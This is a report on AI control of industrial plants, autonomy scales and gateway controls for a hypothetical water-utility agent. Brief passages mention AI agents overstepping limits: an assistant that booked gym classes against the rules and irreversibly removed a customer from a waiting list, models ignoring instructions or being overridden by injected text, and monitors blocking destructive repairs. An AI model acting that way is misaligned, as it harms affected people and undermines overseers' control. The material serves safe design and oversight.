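In January and February 2022, the control systems maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning program operate valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. The program had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation hadn't managed this, so experienced operators had set the valves by hand.

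The program learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. The companies then checked its decisions against past operating data, including how it would have handled earlier problems. They also gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. It controlled the valves only after these checks. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and staff had a plan in case the AI failed.

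The product met its specifications, and according to the companies, people had to do little more than monitor the process. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40 percent less steam use than under manual control, and stable operation despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. This saving isn't comparable with the 9 and 13 percent in buildings, because there the AI replaced a well-tuned automatic controller. The companies' announcements also don't include how often an interlock activated, which would help show whether the AI itself was safe or the older equipment was compensating for its errors.

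The same kind of AI has since been used at a larger plant. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. This process uses a solvent called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the agents again trained on a simulator, took over one section at a time, and left the plant's interlocks intact. In preliminary results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

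Another project aims to automate a whole control room. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that Borouge, a petrochemical company in the United Arab Emirates, completed a proof of concept in a live plant with the American manufacturer Honeywell. The reported gains, such as up to 20 percent more efficiency, are potential rather than measured. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell introduced a product for this purpose in June 2026.

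Other companies still leave the action to people. Honeywell and the oil company TotalEnergies are testing an assistant that warns operators at a Texas refinery of developing problems. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Without the number of false forecasts, it's hard to judge how useful the assistant is. In Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* (November 2026), the German chemical company Evonik describes models that recommend operating conditions at plants in Marl and Antwerp. Daily steam use in one process fell by 6 percent on average after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. Operators review the recommendations before acting on them, but Evonik is developing a way to send them to its control systems automatically.

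The AI at Google, the two cooling plants, JSR and Fadhili makes frequent adjustments during normal operation. It works with numbers and has no language model reading emails or leak reports, so prompt injection isn't a concern. Forged measurements, including false data injection, still are. These projects are good evidence that AI can save energy within fixed limits. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would handle a burst water main correctly, because bursts are rare and a wrong response can cut off a hospital's water.

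### An agent that restarts industrial processes

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to respond to network break-ins, which are rare, at a small plant with two water tanks, two controllers and three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets: those crossing between parts of the network, those between each supervisory computer and the office network, and those between each controller and the supervisory layer. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its network address and passwords, which shuts the attacker out but can briefly interrupt production.

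Packet counts also rise and fall with ordinary work, so the agent has to estimate what an attacker has done. The most successful version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the plant. One guess might be that an intruder has taken over the first computer but hasn't reached a tank. At each step, the agent updates every guess using a model of how the attack could progress, then favours the guesses that best explain the new packet counts. If the first tank is under attack in 150 of the 500 guesses, the agent estimates a 30 percent probability that the tank is under attack. A policy trained by reinforcement learning uses these probabilities to choose an action.

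The policy learned to minimise total penalty points: 10 for each 30-second period with a corrupted tank process, 3 for resetting a process, and 2 for resetting a computer. A rule based only on the current period would reset a process once the probability of corruption passed 30 percent, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. At exactly that probability, seven resets in ten would be unnecessary. The trained policy also takes later periods into account, but it depends on the same penalties. A 3-point penalty for resetting a process may be right for a tank that restarts in seconds but far too low for a chemical reactor that takes a day to restart.

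The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did, and in simulation it also beat a threshold rule. Le and Stadler report only total costs, not rates of unnecessary resets or missed intrusions. Every test also included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would restart a healthy process on an ordinary day. A day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so if the agent wrongly restarted something in 0.1 percent of them (an illustrative figure), there would be about three unnecessary restarts a day.

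The agent also hasn't restarted a real industrial process. The computers, controllers and tanks were simulated in software, and the researchers attacked them while recording 14 days of traffic. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best version relies on a model of how its attacker behaves. An attacker who behaves differently could mislead it. Le and Stadler didn't test whether the agent works on other plants or against other types of attack, and they left operational safety for future work. They plan to test the approach on an industrial testbed next.

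Pogorelec suggests using the probability estimates without the automatic resets. A display could show operators how likely it is that an intruder has taken over each computer. The water utility could start with this display and compare the estimates with later investigations before letting the agent restart anything.

### What the power grid demands of fixed rules

Power grids have long used automation that takes drastic action without an operator. Suppose two lines together carry 1,600 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city, and each can safely carry 1,000. If lightning disconnects one line, the other suddenly has to carry all 1,600 megawatts and may overheat and disconnect too, leaving the city without power.

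A *remedial action scheme* can prevent this. Relays detect that the first line has disconnected, and a controller immediately disconnects 600 megawatts of generation. This brings the second line within its limit, and power stations elsewhere replace the lost generation. The scheme must not act if the two lines were carrying less than 1,000 megawatts beforehand, so operators or software arm it only when the flow is high enough. Other schemes disconnect customers or reroute power. Unlike a protective relay, which mainly isolates faulty equipment, a remedial action scheme disconnects healthy equipment or cuts supply to protect the rest of the grid.

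Such a scheme can cause a blackout by failing to act or by acting when it shouldn't. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid, regulates these schemes in its standard PRC-012-2. Its main requirements are:

| When | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service or changes how it functions | The owner submits the design, the regional reliability coordinator reviews it, normally within four months, and the owner resolves any reliability problems |
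| At least every five years | Grid planners check that the scheme still works and doesn't interfere with other schemes |
| After the scheme acts, or fails to act when it should | The owner analyses, normally within 120 days, whether the trigger was right, the response worked and there were side effects |
| After someone finds a deficiency | The owner prepares a plan to correct it within six months, then carries it out |
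| At least every six years | The owner tests how the scheme functions |

Schemes that can't cause a widespread failure have lighter requirements, including testing only every twelve years. For the others, planners must examine what happens if any single component fails. A faulty component must not keep the grid from meeting its performance requirements when the scheme is needed, and a false activation must not make the grid unstable or set off a chain of failures. Designing for one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. Two controllers that can each act alone protect against a failure to act but double the opportunities for a false activation. Requiring both to agree makes false activations rarer, but then one failed controller can block the response.

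All this applies to rules that an engineer can write on a few pages. A language-model agent would be much harder to review, because there is no complete list of the conditions it responds to or the sequences of actions it might choose. PRC-012-2 also requires a new review for functional changes, which include any change to a scheme's logic other than correcting an error. A four-month review of each new version would be impractical for a program like BCOOLER, which retrains every night. An AI could more easily work alongside such a scheme by recommending when operators should arm it, while fixed logic makes the final decision to disconnect anything.

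The standard doesn't cover water utilities, but the utility could adopt several of its requirements. The easiest is probably the analysis after each action, which should also cover the nights when the agent should have acted but didn't. Testing every six years would be too infrequent for an agent whose model or instructions may change every month.

### The December 2025 guidance

There is no equivalent of PRC-012-2 for AI in industrial plants. The nearest thing is voluntary guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by those of the United States and Australia. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives operators four principles:

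- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how staff may lose skills by relying on it.
- Consider whether AI is justified in the plant at all, or whether an established technology would do the job.
- Establish governance and testing, with clear responsibilities and trials away from the live plant.
- Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and include AI failures in emergency plans.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, citing their unreliability and tendency to invent plausible but false information. In the Purdue model, the agencies place predictive machine learning mainly in the operational layers (0 to 3) and language models in the business layers above. By "safety" they mean physical safety, which would probably include deciding to close a valve before a flooded street becomes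 dangerous. On that reading, the water agent could investigate the burst and wake the engineer, but a person or a fixed rule would have to decide whether to close the valve.

The agencies also prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. An intruder who took over the AI could then read the data but not operate a valve. The AI could not operate one either, so strict one-way transfer works only for an AI that only gives advice. Google's 2018 system sent commands from the cloud, so it needed a connection in the other direction, and it relied on the local control system to check each command. A utility that wants its agent to act could similarly use a gateway that accepts only a few specific commands.

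CISA and its partners advise limiting, but don't forbid, active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend setting thresholds for safety and performance below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is a fallback only if staff keep practising it. To fall back on conventional automation, the plant has to keep its old controllers working and up to date, which reduces the savings from the AI.

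The guidance also sensibly recommends comparing an AI's false positives with how often the real event occurs, a comparison missing from the tests of the restart agent. But it sets no acceptable error rate, response time or testing period, so two utilities could both follow it and give their agents very different powers.

### The operators' case for wider use

Companies that run these plants have practical reasons to want more automation. At JSR, the AI took over adjusting the distillation column's valves, which people had done around the clock. Masataka Masutani, who was in charge of production technology there, also pointed to the retirement of the experienced staff who keep such plants safe. An AI can keep making small corrections every few minutes, and at a large plant even a small percentage reduction in energy use saves a lot of energy. Aramco regards Fadhili as part of a wider plan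 to use AI across its operations to improve efficiency and sustainability and increase shareholder value.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that companies are adopting AI faster than they can manage its risks. He reports that some early adopters are exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, and that pressure from boards and investors leaves less time for testing. He worries that a plant could come to depend on an AI supplier that goes out of business. He also argues that many operators already can't find out why something went wrong, and that autonomous decisions will make this harder. Dragos sells the kind of monitoring he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but a utility can check both points itself by switching the AI off for a day and by trying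 to reconstruct last month's valve movements from its records.

The retirement of experienced staff is the operators' best argument for using AI, but it is also a reason to be careful. JSR's veterans could judge the program's instructions before it operated any valves because they had spent years setting those valves themselves. A plant that adopts AI after its veterans have left will have no one to check the instructions and no one who can easily take over if the AI fails.

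## Levels of autonomy and what they say about who starts an action

Google's cooling software first gave advice to data centre staff and later changed the settings itself. Engineers describe such a change as a move to a higher level of autonomy, and they have been writing scales of these levels since the 1970s. A utility, its supplier and its regulator might all want to describe the water agent with one number from such a scale. For an agent that can act at 3 a.m. with nobody awake, that number should show whether the agent waits for a request or starts by itself, but on most scales it doesn't.

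### The founding scales

The best-known early scale comes from a study of underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later researchers usually quote, the computer:

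1. gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
5. carries out that option if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then carries it out;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to;
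10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal at night, because if the engineer sleeps through the message, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. This makes little difference in a chat, where the person is waiting for the answer anyway, but when a signal starts a run at level 9, the engineer may never learn that the agent closed the valve.

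But all ten levels describe what happens after someone or something has noticed that a decision is needed. At level 7, the water agent closes the valve and then reports it, whether the engineer typed a question or a pressure alarm started the run, so both cases get the same rating.

Sheridan later helped to replace the single scale with four. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) use separate scales, each running from fully manual to fully automatic, for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. They advise designers to choose the levels mainly by how the automation will affect the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

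This describes the water agent much better. It gathers and analyses readings automatically all night. It also decides automatically which valve to close, but it must get the engineer's approval before closing some valves.

The four grades also come closer to showing who starts a run. A trigger involves automatic information gathering and some automatic analysis, so a system that scores low on either can't start itself. High scores on both don't prove that a system starts its own runs, because a chat-initiated agent can read every sensor and analyse all the readings by itself once the engineer has asked it to.

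### Scales used in infrastructure

Several industries have their own scales. The standard IEC 62290 grades the automation of urban railways. TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, grades how far networks run themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published "notional" levels for AI in nuclear plants, which it uses to plan its work. The most familiar scale is J3016 for road vehicles, from SAE, the American engineering society.

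| Scale | Levels | What rises with each level | Who is the fallback | Who may start an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, road vehicles | 0 to 5 | The share of driving the system does, then the range of conditions in which it can do it | The driver up to level 3, the system at levels 4 and 5 | A person switches on the automation or dispatches the vehicle |
| IEC 62290, urban railways | 0 to 4 | The number of tasks the system takes over from the driver | The driver up to grade 2, staff on the train at grade 3, the system and control-room staff at grade 4 | Staff send the train out of the station up to grade 2, staff or the system at grade 3, the system at grade 4 |
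| TM Forum, telecommunications networks | 0 to 5 | The share of monitoring, analysis, decisions and repairs the system does | Network staff below level 5 | Not graded separately, but monitoring passes to the system on the way up |
| NRC, nuclear plants | 0 to 4 | The machine's part in decisions, from advice to full control | A person up to level 3, nobody at level 4 | Not graded |

The railway scale comes closest to grading who starts an action. A grade 2 train accelerates and brakes by itself, but staff are responsible for its departure. A grade 4 train closes its doors and leaves with no staff on board. But its departure is a well-defined action that everybody expects, on a timetable that people wrote. An agent that decides at an unpredictable moment to close a valve has much more discretion.

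SAE's J3016 scale doesn't count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, although it is the part of a car that most resembles a signal-triggered agent. The system applies the brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle. The scale covers only systems that drive continuously, and emergency braking intervenes for a moment. A car with no other automation is therefore at level 0, even though it can brake hard without the driver asking.

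On the NRC's scale, an AI that warns the control room without being asked would be at the same level as one that gives the same warning in reply to a question, because a person makes the decision in both cases.

The same level number also means different things on different scales. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. At level 3, a car drives itself with a person ready to take over, while a medical robot carries out a plan that a person chose and oversees. On a scale for language-model software, level 3 means that the model picks one action from a list. On a scale that grades AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, level 3 means work that takes a person up to a few hours.

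### Scales for AI agents

Three recent scales for AI agents have almost the same number of levels but grade different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the role that an agent's design leaves for its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels to grade how much an agent can do without direction from its principal, the person or group it works for. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade what an organisation allows an agent to do.

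| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the agent does alone | Zheng and colleagues: what the agent is allowed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Nothing | – |
| 1 | Operator, who plans and directs the work | A single task | A small task, when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Give advice |
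| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback and preferences | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Approver, who resolves problems and signs off important actions | All tasks in certain circumstances | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising the steps |
| 5 | Observer, who has only an off-switch | All tasks, without oversight | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

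Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent helps with searches and summaries, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. This supports their main argument that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't simply follow from an agent's capabilities. Every level in the illustration therefore starts with a request.

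They define the user as "an entity, human or AI, who issues an initial request for the agent's services". When a fixed pressure rule starts the water agent, no person or AI has requested anything, so strictly speaking the agent has no user whose role could determine its level. If the trigger is a language model that judges incoming signals, that model might count as the user, but the duty engineer wouldn't. It seems more sensible to treat the engineer as the user, even though she may learn of the run only when her phone rings.

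Feng and colleagues say that a level 1 agent takes no action unless someone invokes it, though it may offer suggestions unasked. In their example, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a web browser, so it is responding to a signal. They also describe a highly autonomous agent that has only a calculator and runs continuously in the background without supervision. Agents can therefore respond to signals at both ends of the scale.

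None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels mentions what starts the agent. A request is arguably a kind of direction, so an agent that works without one might deserve a higher grade, but the scale gives no guidance on how much higher. Their framework is more useful for judging what the agent can damage. It includes a separate scale, *efficacy*, that combines the agent's degree of control with its surroundings:

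| Agent's control | Simulation | Real world, through people | Physical equipment, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A water agent that can close a few side-street valves would score 3. An agent with no access to valves would also score 3 if staff routinely follow its recommendations across several districts and that counts as intermediate control. The equal scores show why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these values as rough guidance, since a person can catch the second agent's bad recommendation before anyone touches a valve.

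### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues grade each system on capability and permission. The capability grade runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. This grade limits the permission grade, so a C3 system can't receive more than A3. The organisation then decides whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if not, can lower the permission as far as A1. If the risk is still too high at A1, the system needs a redesign.

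They apply this to two systems at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in data, including live data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents rates C3, but together they can diagnose a gap, find its cause and start a repair, so the whole system rates C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), because its conclusions are hard to verify and a wrong decision about equipment deep in a well can't easily be undone.

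The examples show that a company can use the two grades to explain its decisions. It is less clear whether the grades improve safety. Zheng and colleagues report no accident or error rates, and they leave for future work how consistently different reviewers assign the levels.

The scale is clear about who starts an action only at the bottom. Agents at A1 "do not initiate actions on their own", and an agent at A2 gives advice in response to a person's instructions. The scale has no proper place for an agent that starts itself every half hour and can only send notifications, though this is probably the safest kind of signal-triggered agent. It isn't at A1 because it starts itself, A2 doesn't quite fit because nobody asked for its advice, and A3 is for agents that carry out actions. The examples don't raise this problem because both ExxonMobil systems respond to requests from staff.

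Levels of autonomy that separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do could also cover who starts an action, if starting were treated as a separate permission. For example, OpenClaw can run an agent on a timer, but an organisation could allow the agent to run only on request. A reviewer would then record what may start the agent separately from what the agent may do afterwards.

### Matching oversight to the task

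Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, assign oversight to individual infrastructure tasks and don't give the whole system a level. They describe four arrangements:

- Fully automated: the system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits. This suits tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds.
- Human on the loop: the system acts while a person monitors it and can take over. This suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
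- Human in the loop: the system can't proceed until a person approves. This suits restoring service or reconfiguring a network, where mistakes can cause serious harm.
- Human in command: people set the goals, limits and rules for escalation. This suits crises that nobody planned for.

One system can use several arrangements at once or switch between them. The water agent could read sensors fully automatically, adjust pump speeds while an engineer monitors it, and wait for approval before closing a valve. Sharma and Pursiainen's recommendations for water systems mostly concern inspection robots. They suggest that a person monitor the robots during routine inspection and approve decisions that affect safety or continuity of service, and closing a valve affects both.

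The burst main is harder to classify, because a person could act in time to limit the damage but not to prevent it. Sharma and Pursiainen list response time as a factor to consider but don't say how many minutes of delay would justify letting an agent act without approval. Their proposal is based on a review of research and standards, and they haven't tested it in a plant.

None of the four arrangements specifies who starts the work. An agent that needs approval could prepare a valve closure because the engineer asked for one or because a gauge reading fell. She would see the same approval screen in both cases, but in the second she would know much less about why it appeared.

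A few other scales do cover initiative. Lassiter and Bent compare several, including one by Morris and colleagues (2023). At level 2 of that scale, an AI "consultant" takes a substantial role only when a person invokes it, while at level 4 the AI drives the interaction. The scale distinguishes between waiting and starting, but it doesn't specify the exact level at which an AI may begin without a request.

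The most direct attempt that Lassiter and Bent include is a scale of "volition" by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026). It runs from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, through 3, for one that independently launches plans with several steps, to 4, for one that keeps directing itself across different situations. The water agent is hard to grade on this scale. It launches a plan with several steps at 3 a.m. with nobody present, which suggests level 3, but its model does nothing until the trigger's message arrives, which suggests level 0. The scale is meant to measure a tendency of the AI system itself. The water agent can start without a person because an engineer wrote a rule that triggers it, even if its model never takes initiative.

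### Grading the water agent

Suppose a pressure alarm starts a run of the utility's agent. The utility lets the agent read any sensor and close one side-street valve on its own, and the agent notifies the engineer afterward. It needs her approval to close the main that feeds the hospital.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The engineer's only role during the run is to approve the most important action |
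| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 | The agent does most tasks alone but needs the engineer for the critical decision |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 for the side street, 3 for the hospital main | Nobody supervises the side-street closure, but the engineer approves the other |

The first two scales give opposite results for the approval of the hospital main. Feng and colleagues grade how much is left for the person to do, which is very little here, so the level is high. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what the agent can do without her, and it can't do the most important thing, so the level is lower. Neither grade is a mistake. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, the utility gets two grades because it has given two permissions. If it has to report one number, the higher one is more cautious, because nobody is there to stop the agent's unsupervised actions.

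It would be hard to justify a 3 on the side street too. Zheng and colleagues allow unapproved actions at A3 if they are reversible. They treat a change to stored code as reversible, and control commands to a chemical process as irreversible. A valve in a live water network is closer to the chemical process. The engineer can reopen it in two minutes, but she can't undo what happens to a fire crew that runs out of water in the meantime.

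Now suppose the engineer starts the run by typing a question, and the permissions stay the same. The grades on the first two scales don't change. On the third, the side-street closure might drop from 4 to 3, because she is at her screen and can interrupt. If she types the question and goes to lunch, the grade is 4 again, so the drop depends on her supervision and not on her request. All three scales can therefore give the same grade to an agent that waits to be asked and one that starts on its own.

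These grades describe the permissions the utility has chosen, which may be too broad. ExxonMobil limited its oilfield system to giving advice, partly because physical actions are hard to reverse. By that reasoning, the water agent should also be at A2, and the engineer should close the valves. Sharma and Pursiainen's approach would let the agent close them, but only after she approved.

### The case against a single scale

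Critics objected to ordered levels of autonomy long before language-model agents existed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop trying to define them. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer, when designers should work out how people and computers will share the work. The best division of work can also change during a mission, so no single level describes the system throughout.

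Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject the idea that autonomy can be measured on a single scale. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. Thirteen years later, ExxonMobil's two grades make a similar distinction, although Zheng and colleagues keep an ordered scale for each.

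A single scale from human to computer, like Sheridan and Verplank's, also implies that people lose control as machines gain autonomy. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, an agent that closes valves by itself is highly automated, but it is also quite controllable if it shows the engineer its reasons as it works and lets her stop it with one button. If the utility removes the display and the button, the agent is just as automated, but she loses control of it. A single scale has no good way to show the difference between these two designs.

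Neighbouring levels can also differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that can earn money, one without help and the other after a single approval. A safety test might rate only the first as dangerous, but the risks are similar if the user simply approves. Level 4 may sometimes amount to level 5, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command.

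Several researchers who proposed autonomy scales explicitly reject the idea that the top level is the goal, though the numbering can make it look that way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's reach is contained, its capabilities are limited and its goals are reliably aligned with people's. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at A1 to A3.

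### Why regulators still want levels

Defenders of autonomy levels argue that a regulator can't negotiate the division of work inside every product and needs to know quickly which products deserve a closer look. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without grades, rules may treat very different agents alike, which would burden harmless agents and leave gaps in the oversight of dangerous ones. They point to self-driving vehicles, where regulators have used a common scale to fit their guidance to each level of automation.

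Companies have the same need internally. At ExxonMobil, reviewers include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers. Zheng and colleagues worry that staff will ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently, so they use short labels such as "hands on" for A1 and "mind off" for A5. They also define the levels by observable behaviour and authority, so that the definitions don't go out of date with each new model.

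The vehicle example only partly supports the defenders. A single number can convey a lot about driving because it is one task and everyone knows roughly what it involves. The water agent reads gauges, writes messages, changes pump speeds and closes valves. The right level may differ for each, and adding more levels wouldn't help with that. It would be better to grade each kind of action separately and record beside each grade what can start the action, which the scales leave out. An entry such as "Side-street valves: level 4, started by a pressure alarm" is still short enough for a regulator's form.

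### Attempts to measure autonomy

A grade is useful to a regulator only if different people assign the same one. To test this, Cihon and colleagues had three researchers rate ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. The ratings were based on source code, since reading it is cheaper than running the agents and avoids the risk of harm during the test. Each application was rated lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its component agents interact, whether it consults a person, and how well people can observe it.

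Much of the rating came from particular settings in the code, such as the AutoGen setting that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at the end, or never. Eight of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for actions, usually because they could execute any code they wrote. Seven received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement because their agents never consulted a person. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has considerable influence over how autonomous the finished agents are.

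The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Interaction between component agents | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |
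| All attributes | 0.64 |

Overall agreement was respectable for a first attempt with ten applications, but it was lowest on actions, which matter most for safety. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code everything these can do. For example, a reviewer who read the water agent's code might find a command to set "valve 14" without learning that a hospital depends on that valve.

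A setting can also overstate human involvement. An AutoGen agent set to always ask for human input may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. The code inspection would count this as close human involvement, but with nobody there to answer, the agent would work like Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, in which the system acts if nobody objects.

None of the five attributes records what starts the agent. This should be relatively easy to find, since a timer, a connection to an alarm system or a rule for incoming email usually appears in the code or its configuration. A sixth attribute with three values (person, clock or outside event) would fit the method well. The reviewer would have to see the whole installation, because the trigger may be in separate software that calls the agent.

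Feng and colleagues have sketched, but not carried out, an "assisted evaluation" that tests agents while they run. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, and gives more help in each later round until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needs to pass.

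The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose the water agent handles 85 of 100 replayed alarms correctly alone, and 92 when an engineer can reject its actions (illustrative numbers). It would be at level 5 with a pass mark of 80, but at level 4 with a pass mark of 90. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. The evaluator also gives the agent each task, so the test can't show whether the agent would have started at the right moment, or at all.

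They hope such tests could support "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent operates, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate after a relevant change, such as adding a tool that can alter a database. Connecting a certified chat agent to a pressure alarm might not change its model or tools, so unless the certificate also listed the permitted triggers, the utility could let the agent act without a person starting it and keep the same certificate.

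## Operational controls and a worked specification

A certificate could list what may start the water agent, but stopping a wrong command takes controls between the model's decision and the valve. A practical place for them is a *gateway*, a small program that holds the only credentials for the valve and pump controllers. The gateway checks each of the agent's requests against set limits and either passes it on or rejects it. The same limits are much weaker when written into the agent's instructions, because the model may ignore them or an attacker's text may override them.

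### What each control does and how it fails

| Control | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of actions with checked arguments | The gateway, which accepts only listed actions with valid values | A wrong choice from the list passes |
| Limits on size and rate | The gateway or the equipment's own controller | Many small changes add up |
| Budgets per run and per day | A counter that the agent can't reset | False alarms use up the budget before a real event |
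| Preconditions | The gateway, which reads the sensors itself just before acting | The readings are false or out of date |
| Trial execution | A simulator, or a small change to the real equipment | The simulator doesn't match the real network |
| Reversal | The gateway, which stores the old setting and can restore it | Effects on people and other systems remain |
| Automatic halt | A monitor that measures the equipment | It has no rule for this kind of failure, or it halts healthy runs |
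| Independent stop | A switch that cuts the gateway's connection to the equipment | It leaves work half done |
| Safe state | The older controllers | A state that is safe in one situation does harm in another |

A limit on the size of each change needs a limit on the total range as well, since ten permitted changes of 0.1 bar add up to a full bar. Similarly, an agent that runs 200 times a day and is allowed to close one valve per run can close 200 valves a day. A daily limit of two closures prevents this, however often the model is wrong. But someone can use up that limit by setting off two false alarms in the evening, before a real burst at night. Once the limit is reached, the gateway should therefore call a person as well as reject further requests.

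Preconditions work only if the model can't declare them satisfied. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an incident-response agent with a monitor that can block a destructive repair until the agent has a valid approval and has saved the system's state. Ordinary software checks whether those steps have happened. The paper's four example runs show how this works but don't measure how much harm it prevents. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, an independent evaluator checks each proposed action and reports the first check that the action fails. If the water utility's gateway also reported the failed check, the engineer could see at once why it had rejected a command.

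For a trial, the gateway could calculate the pressures that closing the valve would cause, or close it by a fifth and compare the readings with the calculation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends a similar step for computer systems, called a canary rollout, in which a small part of the system gets the change first and the change is reversed if there are signs of trouble.

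An agent's actions can be hard to reverse, even in software. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which rewinding an agent's chat transcript didn't undo its changes to files, but restoring saved copies of the system did. In another experiment they cite, data left on the model's server by a cancelled attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Clearing that data fixed all of them. Other changes can't be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and couldn't put that customer back.

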